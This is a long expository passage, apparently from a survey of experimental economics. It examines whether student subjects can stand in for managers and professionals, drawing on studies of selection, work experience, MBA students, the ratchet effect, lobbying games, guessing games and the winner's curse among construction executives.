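A French experiment that Fréchette describes helps separate the effects of age and work. Charness and Villeval had employees of two manufacturing companies, students and retired people play a public good game. Senior workers, who were 54 on average, contributed more than junior workers, who averaged 25. That gap could come from age or from years of employment. But the junior workers also contributed more than the students, who averaged 21, and a four-year age difference is unlikely to explain that. Having a job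 may have made the difference, or people who take factory jobs at that age may be more cooperative to begin with.

The evidence on wealth is thinner. In the Dutch study of the Allais problem, people with higher incomes and more savings violated the standard theory less often, but so did people with university degrees, and wealth and education often go together. The most direct test of wealth's effect in a strategy game would be to vary the stakes within each group and see whether managers playing for ten times as much behave more like students.

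### Selection into management and into experiments

Some people choose management, and firms hire and promote only some of them, so who becomes a manager is not random. If firms promote people who get along with rivals and partners, managers will cooperate more than students in an experiment, even if the job has taught them nothing. If firms promote their most aggressive salespeople, managers will cooperate less than students.

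Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 chief executives from China's Yangtze delta with a control group of 200 other people in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013). The executives were more willing to accept uncertainty that came from other people's choices, both when competing with them and when trusting them, but the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to lotteries. An experiment that measured only attitudes to lotteries would have missed the difference that matters in strategy games. In a market-entry game, for example, such executives would probably enter more often than the control group.

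The comparison cannot show whether these people became chief executives because they accepted this kind of uncertainty or came to accept it by running a company. To find out, a researcher would have to test people when they are young and follow their careers. The control group was also not made up of students, so the study does not measure the difference between executives and the students who usually take part in experiments.

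Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, compared much larger pools. They paid almost all the undergraduates at one university to complete a survey of economic choices, and gave the same survey to a representative sample of Americans and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The students' behaviour set bounds on behaviour in the other two groups, and the same traits tended to go together in all three. A bound for the general public may not hold for managers, who are an unusual part of that public.

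The other groups' answers were also noisier than the students', and noise can look like a real difference. Suppose that 90% of both students and executives prefer the higher of two prices, but the executives are in a hurry and make a fifth of their choices at random. The executives will then choose the higher price only 82% of the time. Repeating some questions would show how often players contradict themselves.

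People also choose whether to take part in experiments, so the results could be unrepresentative even of students. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2010), in *Did we Overestimate the Role of Social Preferences?*, tested this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to donate up to 12 francs to two charitable funds. Of 16,666 students, 1,783 had taken part in an economics experiment at least once. In their first semester, before any of them could have taken part, 75% of both the future participants and the other students gave to at least one fund. The experiments had therefore not attracted unusually generous students, although participants differed in other ways, such as being more likely to study law or medicine.

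This is reassuring about student volunteers, but it doesn't show whether managers who volunteer resemble those who don't. To check, a researcher would need a record of behaviour, like the Zurich donations, for all the managers invited.

Falk and colleagues also ran a trust game by post with about 300 students and 1,000 other residents of Zurich. Each sender had 20 francs, and the researchers tripled whatever the sender passed on. Students sent 13.47 francs on average and the others sent 13.17, a difference that chance could easily explain. Students who received money returned about 15% less than non-students did. But both groups returned more when they were sent more, with non-students returning 1.60 francs for every extra franc sent and students 1.54. Students would therefore have been good stand-ins for estimating how people respond to being sent more money, but poor ones for estimating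 how much people return overall. According to Fréchette, the published version no longer found a significant gap in the amounts returned once the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

In the Oxford trust game, 35% of student senders trusted the other player, compared with 82% of non-students, but in the Zurich game there was no gap between the two groups. The Zurich experiment deserves more weight because it had about ten times as many players and recruited its non-students from a random sample of residents. Senders in Zurich could also choose how much to risk, whereas those in Oxford had to risk everything or nothing.

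### When experience becomes expertise

Experience is time spent doing a task, and expertise is demonstrably better performance at it, gained through practice and feedback. A manager can easily have experience without expertise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop reliable intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and if they have a long time to learn those cues with prompt, clear feedback. James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992), which lists livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers and personnel selectors among those who perform badly. Experts tend to do better when the task repeats and feedback is available, and worse when they have to predict human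 behaviour.

Many strategic decisions meet these conditions poorly. A company may decide whether to enter a new market only every few years, and the result may take several more to appear. By then exchange rates, staff and competitors have changed, so the manager cannot tell how much the decision contributed to the result. A manager who stays out of a market never learns what entering would have earned. Rivals also learn, so a rule that predicted their behaviour last year may fail once they notice it.

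Managers who make only a few strategic decisions can learn little from the results. Suppose a good strategist succeeds in 60% of market entries and a mediocre one in 50%, and each makes ten in a career. The mediocre strategist will have at least as many successes about 41% of the time, so neither the managers nor the people who promote them could reliably tell who was better. If each made 1,000 entries, the good strategist would almost certainly have more successes.

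Some strategic work involves frequent decisions with quick results. An online seller who changes prices every day and sees the sales the next morning has a much better chance of becoming an expert than a chief executive who plans acquisitions. Researchers should therefore ask what kinds of decisions a manager has made and how quickly the results came back, as well as how many years the manager has worked. By this standard, laboratory games are good places to learn. In Normann and colleagues' pricing game, for example, each player made about 100 pricing decisions in a single session.

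Research on trading shows how quickly people can learn in a laboratory and how hard it is to separate learning from selection. Many people value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Fréchette describes experiments in which John List found no such effect among sports-card traders who made 11 or more trades a month. The traders may have learned to let go of their cards, or people who are reluctant to part with things may trade less. Engelmann and Hollard made some participants trade in three consecutive rounds. Those participants no longer showed the effect, so practice alone can remove it. Fréchette remarks that people must learn rather inefficiently in the market if three rounds in a laboratory have the same effect as years of intense trading.

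Good feedback does not remove every bias either. Golfers see the result of each stroke immediately and repeat the same strokes for years, yet Pope and Schweitzer found that even the best professionals on the PGA Tour are loss-averse, meaning they react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. They play better than other people despite this harmful habit. Likewise, a manager may outperform competitors without making the decisions that theory prescribes.

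### MBA students as an intermediate group

Full-time MBA students fall between undergraduates and managers. They are older than undergraduates, have usually held professional jobs and intend to go back to business, but they live as students and are almost as easy to recruit as undergraduates. Comparing MBA students with undergraduates at the same university therefore holds more constant than comparing executives with undergraduates.

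Hannan, Kagel and Moser (2001) made such a comparison at the University of Pittsburgh in *Partial Gift Exchange in an Experimental Labor Market*. In each of about 12 rounds, players acting as firms offered wages, and players acting as workers accepted an offer and chose an effort level from 0.1 to 1. Effort cost the worker money and earned the firm money. The players were anonymous and met new partners every round, so firms could not reward or punish a worker later.

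At a wage of 60, for example, a worker who chose the lowest effort kept 40 units of laboratory money, and a highly productive firm earned 6. A worker who chose an effort of 0.4 kept 36, and the firm earned 24. A selfish worker would always choose the lowest effort, and a firm that expected this would offer the lowest wage.

Both groups gave more effort at higher wages, but the MBA students gave much more. Their average effort was above 0.36 at the highest wages, while the undergraduates' never rose above 0.27. Among the undergraduates, 39% of workers chose the lowest effort in every round or in all but one, compared with 6% of the MBA students. MBA students running highly productive firms offered an average wage of 59.4, compared with 45.0 for undergraduates. The MBA students ended up further from the theoretical prediction and earned 41% more per round.

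Hannan and colleagues attribute the difference to work experience. Most American undergraduates have worked only in minimum-wage jobs, where people expect minimum effort, while MBA students have often held jobs that combine good pay with extra effort. The researchers tested this explanation by letting firms request a level of effort, which workers were free to ignore. If undergraduates did not already link higher pay with more effort, the request should have made that link clear to them. The requests raised undergraduates' effort at higher wages and had no overall effect on MBA students' effort, but the gap between the groups remained large.

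The best evidence comes from a related experiment that Hannan ran with MBA students only. Those with more professional experience than the median chose an average effort of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for those with less. Admission to business school cannot explain this gap, because everyone was in the same programme. Age might explain it, though, since students with more experience are also likely to be older.

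Hannan and colleagues also consider two rival explanations. The MBA students might have been more close-knit, but four of the sessions took place in the first two months of the programme, and students in later sessions were no more generous. Or they might have worked hard early on to keep wages high. Effort should then have collapsed in the last rounds, but it hardly fell.

The explanation fits undergraduates elsewhere less well. Austrian students in an earlier version of the game had received an average wage of 58.7 and responded to high wages much as the Pittsburgh MBA students did. Students at Berkeley had also put in similar effort. The choice of university can matter about as much as the choice between undergraduates and MBA students. A researcher comparing the MBA students with Austrian undergraduates might have concluded that work experience made no difference.

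### Who counts as a manager

Working managers who study part-time are harder to classify as either students or managers. Chng's *Incentive Compensation Schemes Shouldn't Be 'One Size Fits All'* reports two experiments in which people enrolled in a part-time MBA programme in north-east China played a management simulation. Chng calls them "experienced Chinese managers". In one experiment, players whose pay depended on the company's results spent more time and money on its image when the company was doing badly and the press was reporting it. Chng draws conclusions about senior executives and advises companies on how to pay them. Another researcher could call the same people business students and treat the conclusions as an inference from a convenience sample.

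Whether researchers classify executive MBA students as managers or students can change what a result means. If executive MBA students play a game just as undergraduates do, a researcher who considers them managers will count this as evidence that students can stand in for managers, while one who considers them students will see only a comparison between two kinds of students. Fréchette counts David Cooper's executive MBA students as professionals, so his tally depends partly on this choice.

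Even participants accurately described as managers can hold very different jobs. A manager studying part-time may supervise three people and never set a price, and may differ as much from a chief executive as from an undergraduate. People in executive programmes have also chosen to return to school, and some may have studied the theory being tested. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by reporting what participants decide at work, how many people they supervise and how long they have supervised others. They would need to check the same details for managers recruited online.

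Researchers could also make more use of executive programmes by comparing students who set prices at work with classmates of the same age who do not. If the two groups play a pricing game differently, wealth, ability and the decision to return to school are less likely to be the cause. The difference could still reflect the kind of people who end up in pricing jobs, rather than the effect of the work.

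### Students who become experienced players

Students can gain experience as experimental subjects. University laboratories invite the same volunteers repeatedly, and some students take part in dozens of sessions. They may learn what experimenters usually test or how other players tend to behave, and so become different from both managers and other students.

Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani (2016), in *Does Experience Affect Fairness, Reciprocity and Cooperation in Lab Experiments?*, compared people in Cologne who had been in at least 15 experiments with people who had been in one to five. Both groups played the dictator and trust games, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both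 defect. The two groups did not behave significantly differently. The study left out complete beginners, so it could not detect any change that happens in a student's first session.

Earlier findings were mixed, and the kind of experience seems to matter. Medda and colleagues cite Matthey and Regner, who found that people who had taken part in more sessions kept more for themselves, but only if those sessions had used similar games. Conte and co-authors found that people who had played a public good game or a prisoner's dilemma before contributed less to a public good and predicted other people's contributions more accurately. The most relevant results for research on managers come from two market experiments in the 1980s, in which highly experienced players were more effective as monopolists and better at keeping prices high without an agreement. An experimenter who tests a pricing policy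 on experienced players of pricing games could therefore find higher prices than one who recruits beginners from the same university.

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of practice from that of selection, because students choose whether to come back. Those who return may enjoy games, need the money or have earned well the first time. A laboratory could separate the two effects by inviting a random half of its new volunteers to several pricing experiments and the other half to unrelated ones, then having everyone play the same game.

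## Anticipating an opponent's response

Managers deal with rivals, suppliers and head offices for years, so they may be better than students at foreseeing how an opponent will respond. If so, experiments with students will make firms look less strategic than they are. A player can foresee a response by working out what the opponent stands to gain, or by remembering what similar opponents have done. Students can work out an opponent's gains on their first day in a laboratory, but they need to play the game repeatedly to gain experience of opponents. Managers may already have that experience from work.

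### Hiding productivity from a planner

In a centrally planned economy, a planner sets production targets for firms. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that the firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce. The planner can learn from the firm's output, but a firm that reveals high productivity will get a tougher target next time, so it has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

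Managers outside planned economies face the same problem when head office bases next year's target on this year's results. The size of the effect is hard to measure in real companies. *The Ratchet Effect* studies high-level managers using annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, and uses a theoretical model to show that earlier tests could detect the effect where there was none.

*Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) compares Chinese students and textile managers in a game based on this problem. In a simplified version with invented payoffs, half of the firms are productive and half are not. Each firm knows its own type and chooses a low or a high output. The planner sees the output but not the type, then sets an easy or a tough target. The table gives the firm's payoff.

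| Firm and output | Easy target | Tough target |
|---|---|---|
| Productive firm, low output | 80 | 40 |
| Productive firm, high output | 100 | 60 |
| Unproductive firm, low output | 70 | 20 |
| Unproductive firm, high output | 30 | 0 |

The planner wants to give a productive firm a tough target and an unproductive firm an easy one. A productive firm is worth 80 to the planner with a tough target and 50 with an easy one, while an unproductive firm is worth 20 with a tough target and 70 with an easy one.

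Suppose a player runs a productive firm and ignores how the planner will respond. High output earns 20 more than low output whichever target the planner sets, so the player chooses high output. An unproductive firm would never do that, so the planner infers that the firm is productive and sets a tough target, and the firm earns 60.

A player who foresees this chooses low output. If all productive firms do the same, half of the firms with low output are productive, and the planner earns an average of 60 from easy targets and 50 from tough ones. The planner therefore sets an easy target, and the productive firm earns 80. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of firm choose the same output.

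If planners give easy targets to a share *p* of low-output firms and a share *q* of high-output firms, a productive firm earns 40 + 40*p* on average from low output and 60 + 40*q* from high output. It therefore gains from hiding its productivity behind low output only when *p* − *q* is more than one half. A player who chooses high output may have thought about the planner's response and expected a smaller difference.

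The real game had more output levels and three pooling equilibria, at outputs of one, two and three. Cooper and colleagues ran 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers. Pay was five times the standard rate in all the manager sessions and some of the student sessions, and standard in the rest. Each session had 36 games, and the players switched between the roles of firm and planner after every six. Some sessions used neutral instructions, while others used instructions that referred to easy and tough contracts and high-productivity firms.

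According to Fréchette, most players with productive firms began by choosing roughly the output that would have been best if the planner had already known their type. Planners responded by giving easier contracts to firms that produced one to three units than to those that produced more. A growing number of productive firms then hid their type, and play moved towards an output of two. The move was slow, and a substantial share of productive firms still revealed their type in the last 12 games. Play changed in much the same way among students and managers.

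The two groups differed mainly in how they reacted to the business description.

| Change | Students | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold pay, playing as firms | More hiding at first, no difference by the end | Not tested |
| Fivefold pay, playing as planners | No effect | Not tested |
| Business description, playing as firms | No effect | More hiding in later games |
| Business description, playing as planners | Fewer mistakes, but only at standard pay | Much larger gap between the targets for low and high outputs |

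The usual interpretation is that the description reminded managers of a situation they knew. That may be right, but the managers who hid more were also facing other managers as planners, who were punishing high output more heavily. The description could have made hiding more profitable without making anyone better at foreseeing a response. The extra hiding appeared in later games, after players had seen how planners behaved, which fits this explanation. An experimenter could test it by comparing managers and students who run firms against the same student planners.

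The results under neutral instructions don't suggest that managers generally reason further ahead than students. But managers at work never see their problems in neutral language. A forecast based on students given neutral instructions may therefore underestimate how much productivity managers will hide under a target scheme.

### When a business description helps students

A meaningful description can help students too. Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, cite a well-known puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to choose the two that would test whether every A has a 4 on its back. Only about 10% of people correctly choose the A and the 7. When researchers replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and asked people to check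 for underage drinkers, about 70% got it right.

Cooper and Kagel tested whether a description would also help students in a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. The monopolist has high or low costs, with equal probability, and chooses an output from 1 to 7. The other firm sees the output but not the costs. It would gain by entering if the monopolist's costs are high and lose if they are low.

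A monopolist that ignored the threat of entry would choose 2 if its costs were high and 4 if they were low. A high-cost monopolist can therefore disguise itself by choosing 4. In one version of the game, an entrant who cannot tell the two types apart expects to earn 187 from entering and 250 from staying out, so the disguise can work. In another version, the entrant expects to earn 350 from entering and still 250 from staying out, so the disguise fails if every high-cost monopolist uses it. To prove that its costs are low, a low-cost monopolist then has to choose 6 or 7, which a high-cost one could not profitably copy.

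Some students read about "A players" and "B players", and others about an existing firm and another firm deciding which market to enter. In the early rounds, far more high-cost monopolists disguised themselves as low-cost ones when the instructions described a business. The gap then narrowed as the students with neutral instructions learned to do the same. Cooper and Kagel conclude that the description partly replaced experience. They did not expect students to have direct experience of market entry, so a description can evidently help people who have never done the job.

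The result from China is harder to generalize because the business description hardly affected students in the ratchet game but clearly affected students in the market-entry game. Experimenters cannot assume that describing a task realistically will help only managers.

In both experiments, it is also easy to mistake learning for foresight. In the market-entry game, students could choose 2, notice that entrants kept coming in but stayed out when firms chose 4, and switch to 4 without ever putting themselves in the entrant's place. Cooper and Kagel found that a model of players who adapt to past results in this way described behaviour better than theories in which players reason their way to an equilibrium. The first few rounds are therefore the best test of foresight, and in China the managers were about as shortsighted as the students at the start.

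### Lobbyists and students

In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) compared 142 students at the University of Amsterdam with 30 professionals whose work consists of influencing others' decisions. They recruited the professionals, mostly public-affairs and public-relations officers, at two Dutch conferences on public affairs.

One player, the sender, sees whether a disk is white or black. The other, the responder, knows only that the chance of white is two thirds. The sender can pay to send a true or false message about the colour, and the responder then chooses B1 or B2. The sender stands for a lobbyist with private information and the responder for a policymaker, although the instructions called them A and B. The table shows the payoffs in Dutch guilders when a message costs 0.5, before subtracting that cost.

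| Disk | Responder chooses B1 | Responder chooses B2 |
|---|---|---|
| White | Sender 2, responder 3 | Sender 4, responder 1 |
| Black | Sender 1, responder 0 | Sender 7, responder 1 |

The sender always wants B2. The responder earns 1 from B2 whatever the disk's color, and 3 from B1 if the disk is white, so B1 is better whenever the chance of white is above one third. Without any message, the responder should therefore choose B1. If the disk is black, both players would be better off with B2, so a believable message would help them both. But if responders believed every message, senders would also pay to send one when the disk was white.

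The equilibrium that Potters and van Winden use as their benchmark involves some deception. Senders always send a message when the disk is black and send one a quarter of the time when it is white. In 12 typical rounds, the four black disks produce four messages and the eight white disks produce two. A third of all messages come from senders with white disks, which leaves responders indifferent between B1 and B2. Responders choose B2 after a quarter of messages, so a sender with a white disk who pays 0.5 for a one-in-four chance of gaining 2 breaks even.

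In another version, a message cost 1.5 and the other payoffs were slightly different. Senders should send messages as often as before, but responders should now choose B2 after three quarters of them. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners. Professionals played for four times as much money as students, so they could expect to earn about 80 guilders for the hour, close to the researchers' estimate of their take-home pay.

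| Behaviour | Theory | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a message when the disk was black | 100% | 70% | 87% |
| Sent a message when the disk was white | 25% | 46% | 46% |
| Chose B2 after a message, low cost | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Chose B2 after a message, high cost | 75% | 50% | 65% |

Students and professionals behaved alike in most respects. Both sent messages more often when the disk was black, and expensive messages persuaded both more easily than cheap ones. Both also made the mistake of sending fewer messages after white disks when messages became more expensive, although the theory predicts no change. The share of white disks followed by a message fell from 55% to 37% among students and from 52% to 34% among professionals. A researcher who had used only students would have estimated this effect almost exactly, though only one session with professionals used the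 higher cost.

Professionals came closer to equilibrium as senders than students did because they more often paid to send a message when the disk was black. They also earned more per round, 2.10 guilders on the students' scale compared with the students' 1.86, although chance could explain that difference. The evidence that the two groups differed in their overall distance from the theory is weak. Potters and van Winden compared whole sessions, because players in the same session influence one another, and only three sessions had professionals. A gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about 9% of the time, or 15% after allowing for white disks being more common.

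A few very honest people account for much of the gap. Three of the 15 professional senders always sent a message when the disk was black and never when it was white, compared with three of about 70 students. Without these six, most of the differences disappear, although the professionals still sent more messages about black disks. The equilibrium requires occasional deception, so the honest senders were not following it. They still brought the professionals' average closer to it, because the other 12 professionals sent messages after about 57% of white disks, more than the students did.

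Potters and van Winden attribute the honesty to lobbyists' codes of conduct, which forbid cheating and misinforming. If so, the professionals came closer to the theory by obeying a rule rather than by thinking further ahead. As responders, who had to judge whether other people's messages were honest, they did no better than students. The professionals also did not adapt more to experience. Potters and van Winden still consider students acceptable surrogates for research on lobbying, mainly because the effects generally go in the same direction in both groups.

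### Counting steps of reasoning

In the number-guessing game, the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The game measures foresight in a way that depends less on professional knowledge. Economists also call it the beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

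Researchers classify players by how many steps of reasoning their guesses imply. A level-0 player does not think about the others and may choose any number from 0 to 100, so a group of them averages about 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to choose 33 and picks 22. The next step gives 15, and a player at level *k* chooses

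50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses approach 0, which is the only equilibrium. If everyone else chooses 0, nobody can win with a higher number.

The lowest guess is seldom the best one. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, so someone who guesses 22 beats someone who reasons all the way to 0. A high guess can therefore come from a player who cannot reason further or from one who doubts that others will. This matters when comparing groups because executives playing other executives may expect different guesses from their opponents than students playing other students do.

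Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) is the classic experiment with students. Her German students guessed about 37 on average in the first round, which suggests that many reasoned one or two steps. Newspaper and magazine readers went further. Fréchette reports that contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business paper *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* all produced clusters of guesses at 33, 22 and 0. Students in laboratories produced only the first two clusters.

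The readers of the two business newspapers presumably included many managers, but the contest organizers collected no information about who took part. Readers also chose to enter and had time to think, look up the answer or ask a friend. Their lower guesses therefore provide little evidence about whether managers reason further than students under the same conditions.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, allows a more direct comparison because it includes results from many groups. About 20 chief executives averaged 38, almost the same as Nagel's students. Portfolio managers averaged 24 and students at the California Institute of Technology 23. Which university or profession people came from thus made a far bigger difference than whether they were students or executives. With so few executives, their true average could be several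 points higher or lower, but the result gives no reason to expect them to reason further than ordinary students.

The executives' age may have hidden some of their strategic skill. When Belot and colleagues ran this guessing game in Oxford, age seemed to explain much of the students' lead. Even expert chess players guess much as students do, so skill at another strategic game does not guarantee low guesses.

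Camerer, Ho and Chong also changed the assumption that each player expects everyone else to be exactly one step behind. In their model, players know that others differ, but each believes that all the others reason fewer steps. The share of players who reason *k* steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. They found that an average of about 1.5 fits many games. At that value, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and the rest take more. A player who takes two steps then expects to meet level-0 and level-1 players in the proportion 40 to 60. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, so this player guesses 27 instead of 22. The model gives economists a single number for comparing the depth of reasoning of different groups, including groups of real firms.

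### Predictions and choices

Players' choices show only indirectly what they expect from an opponent, so some experimenters also ask them. *Strategic decisions: behavioral differences between CEOs and others* reports an experiment with 200 chief executives of medium-sized firms and 200 comparable people in other jobs. Both groups played three two-person games for money and said what they expected their opponents to do.

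The executives cooperated more and acted less aggressively than the control group, and they earned much more. But they did not consistently choose the action that would have earned them the most if their stated expectations were right, so their higher earnings alone are not evidence of better foresight. The control group consisted of people comparable to the executives rather than students, so the experiment cannot show how students would have compared. It does show that managers can do well in a strategy game without following the reasoning that the theory assumes.

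### Strategic skill in real markets

Economists have also used the steps-of-reasoning approach to study managers' decisions at work. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao's *Who Thinks about the Competition?* (2011) examines American local telephone markets shortly after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. New companies had to decide which cities to enter, and a city that looked attractive to one was likely to attract the others. A manager who considered only the number of customers might choose a large city and find it crowded with competitors, while one who also considered where competitors would go might choose a smaller city with few of them.

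Goldfarb and Xiao found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. They built a model similar to Camerer, Ho and Chong's and used it to estimate how well each manager anticipated rivals' decisions. These estimates helped predict which companies would succeed later, based on data not used in the estimation. Average ability rose after many of the companies had failed. The less strategic managers may have gone out of business, or the survivors may have learned, so the increase alone cannot show whether experience made managers better at anticipating rivals.

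The estimates also depend on the model. A company run by an experienced manager may have avoided crowded cities because it had better market research or easier access to capital. The link with later success suggests the model measures something useful about managers, but a manager who is good at hiring and controlling costs would also be more likely to succeed.

Ali Hortaçsu, Fernando Luco, Steven Puller and Dongni Zhu studied a market with much more frequent decisions in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019). Electricity generators in Texas repeatedly submitted schedules of how much power they would supply at each price. The researchers had good data on the generators' costs, so they could calculate each firm's most profitable schedule and compare it with the one the firm submitted. Large firms came fairly close, but many small firms asked such high prices for extra power that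 they failed to sell electricity they could have produced at a profit.

The pattern persisted even though the firms bid repeatedly, so frequent practice does not always eliminate bad strategy. But the small firms may have lacked incentive rather than ability, since a skilled trading team costs money and a firm with little electricity to sell may gain too little from better bids to pay for one. In a laboratory, where every player faces the same payoffs and has only the game to think about, managers from small firms might play as well as those from large firms.

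Both field studies show that managers, or the firms they run, differ in strategic skill, but they can't show that managers are better strategists than students because neither study included students. An economist could compare the two groups by giving them the same market-entry game and estimating the average number of steps of reasoning in each. Even if the averages matched, students could be poor stand-ins for the managers in a particular market. In Texas, the large firms had the most influence on prices and also bid most skilfully, so a forecast based on players of average skill could be wrong about prices.

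## Habits carried from work into the laboratory

Strategic skill that serves a manager well at work may be useless in a laboratory game. Psychologists call applying something learned in one setting to another "transfer". Transfer is harder when two tasks have the same structure but look different. For example, a footballer taking a penalty and a card player choosing between red and black both need to be unpredictable, but nothing about the cards suggests football. If skill transferred easily, professionals would beat students at games that share the structure of their work, but in several experiments they did no better, and in one of the earliest they did much worse.

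### Wool buyers and a falling price

The nine experienced wool buyers in Burns's 1985 experiment earned much less than the nine second-year economics students. As Fréchette describes it, Burns ran 15 auctions, five a week, in a format close to the real wool market's. Bidders called out rising prices for identical lots in fixed supply. Each bidder wanted two lots and paid a penalty for each one they failed to buy, to reflect the heavy pressure on real wool buyers to fill their orders. Demand stayed the same within each week and changed from one week to the next.

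The wool buyers bid up to the full value of their first lot. For their second, they bid up to its value plus the penalty for not buying it. If a second lot is worth 50 to a buyer and the penalty is 20, paying 70 is no worse than going without. But if the price falls to 45 later in the session, a buyer who waits saves 25. The students bid much as the wool buyers did on the first day, but after that they made more of their purchases at or near the competitive price, at which supply equals demand.

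Prices fell sharply during every session, yet seven of the nine wool buyers said afterwards that they had not noticed. Their work explains this, because real wool varies in quality and a lot that sells for less than the last is probably worse. A buyer therefore loses little by ignoring price movements within a day. In Burns's market every lot was the same, so a lower price meant a better deal.

The groups' different incentives could account for some of the gap in earnings, but they do not explain why the wool buyers missed the price fall. Buyers who hoped to be named the best trader had a strong reason to look for bargains. The habit did not stop the buyers from responding to the market, since both groups adjusted their bids in the expected direction when demand changed between weeks.

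Fréchette attributes many differences between professionals and students to habits that professionals bring from work, or to the absence of workplace cues in the laboratory. The honest lobbyists in the experiment by Potters and van Winden may be another example.

### The winner's curse

Suppose several construction firms are bidding to build a bridge. It would cost each of them the same amount to build, but none of them knows how much. Each firm estimates the cost and offers a price, and the lowest offer wins. Economists call this a common-value auction. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner is usually the firm that underestimated the cost the most. A firm that does not allow for this will tend to win the contracts it has underpriced and lose money on them, a problem known as the winner's curse.

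Suppose the true cost is $100 and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $12 below it to $12 above. If four firms bid, their estimates will on average be $92.80, $97.60, $102.40 and $107.20. If every firm adds $4 for profit, the firm with the lowest estimate wins with an offer of $96.80 and loses $3.20. More generally, if *N* firms bid and the largest possible error is *ε*, a firm with an estimate of *c* should expect the following cost if its estimate turns out to be the lowest:

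c + ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)

The table shows the winner's average profit when the largest error is $12.

| Amount every firm adds to its estimate | Four firms | Seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | −$3.20 | −$5.00 |
| $8 | $0.80 | −$1.00 |
| $12 | $4.80 | $3.00 |

In equilibrium, firms add roughly the full $12. The winner needs a larger margin to break even when there are more rivals, because the lowest of seven estimates is likely to be further off than the lowest of four. This counters the incentive a firm may have to cut its price when it faces more competition.

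Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, ran this kind of auction with students and construction executives. Economics majors at the University of Houston played in three sessions. The fourth session had five executives from local construction companies, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. All but one had prepared bids for many years. Four players bid in each round, and the largest possible error was $6, $12 or $24.

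| | Students | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 96 | 24 |
| Winner's average profit | −$0.37 | −$1.01 |
| Average profit in equilibrium | $5.02 | $5.42 |
| Winning offers too low to break even on average | 66% | 67% |
| All offers too low to break even on average | 55% | 49% |

The executives suffered from the winner's curse about as badly as the students and showed little sign of learning over the session. Five people are too few to establish that executives and students are alike, but the result is stronger evidence that long experience of bidding for contracts does not guarantee protection from the curse in a new auction.

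Dyer and colleagues reject the explanation that the executives did not take the game seriously. The executives asked relevant questions, could have earned almost $100 in three hours, and based their offers on their estimates. The two groups reacted differently to uncertainty. As the possible error grew, the students eventually made a profit, while the executives' losses increased. The students may have left themselves larger margins because they were more averse to risk.

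The executives then played with seven bidders, two of them students who had played before. When the largest error was $12, the average loss grew from $0.57 to $1.98. The executives were right to raise their offers, but they raised them too little. In some rounds the experimenters announced the highest of the seven estimates. Equilibrium theory predicted that this information would lower the winning offer by $1.60. The winning offer instead rose by $2.91, apparently because bidders learned from the announcement that their own estimates were too low. It had also risen in earlier experiments with students. A government agency deciding whether to publish its cost estimates would therefore have predicted these executives' response better from the student experiments than from the theory.

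### How contractors avoid losses at work

These executives ran successful businesses, which they could not have done if they had regularly bid below cost. In *Bidding in common value auctions*, Dyer and Kagel (1996) give three reasons for the difference. Construction industry practices let contractors escape the consequences of bidding too low. Experienced contractors have also learned to evaluate jobs in ways that keep them from bidding too low. Finally, firms' costs differ, so a low offer may come from a firm that can do the work cheaply.

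The earlier paper gives examples of how a contractor may be able to reduce losses, such as renegotiating the price or recovering money through change orders, which are alterations to the contract after work has begun. Even so, everyone the researchers interviewed could describe projects that had lost a lot of money. The executives also seem to have been thinking about differences in cost in the laboratory. After hearing the instructions, someone asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" At work, a firm with idle crews can afford a lower offer than a busy one, but in the game everyone's cost was the same.

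Whether students can stand in for contractors depends partly on which of the three protects contractors most. If it is change orders, students might avoid losses just as well as contractors do in a game that includes change orders. If it is knowledge of particular kinds of job, students would not be good stand-ins even in a realistic game.

Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, tested whether sports-card dealers at a show in Tucson had learned to protect themselves from overpaying. They auctioned an abstract item with an unknown value. With four bidders, a player had to bid below his or her estimate by at least 60% of the largest possible error to avoid the winner's curse. Dealers bid below their estimates by 93% of that error on average, and other visitors to the show by only 40%. The dealers had no cards to inspect, so their caution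 did not depend on knowing the goods.

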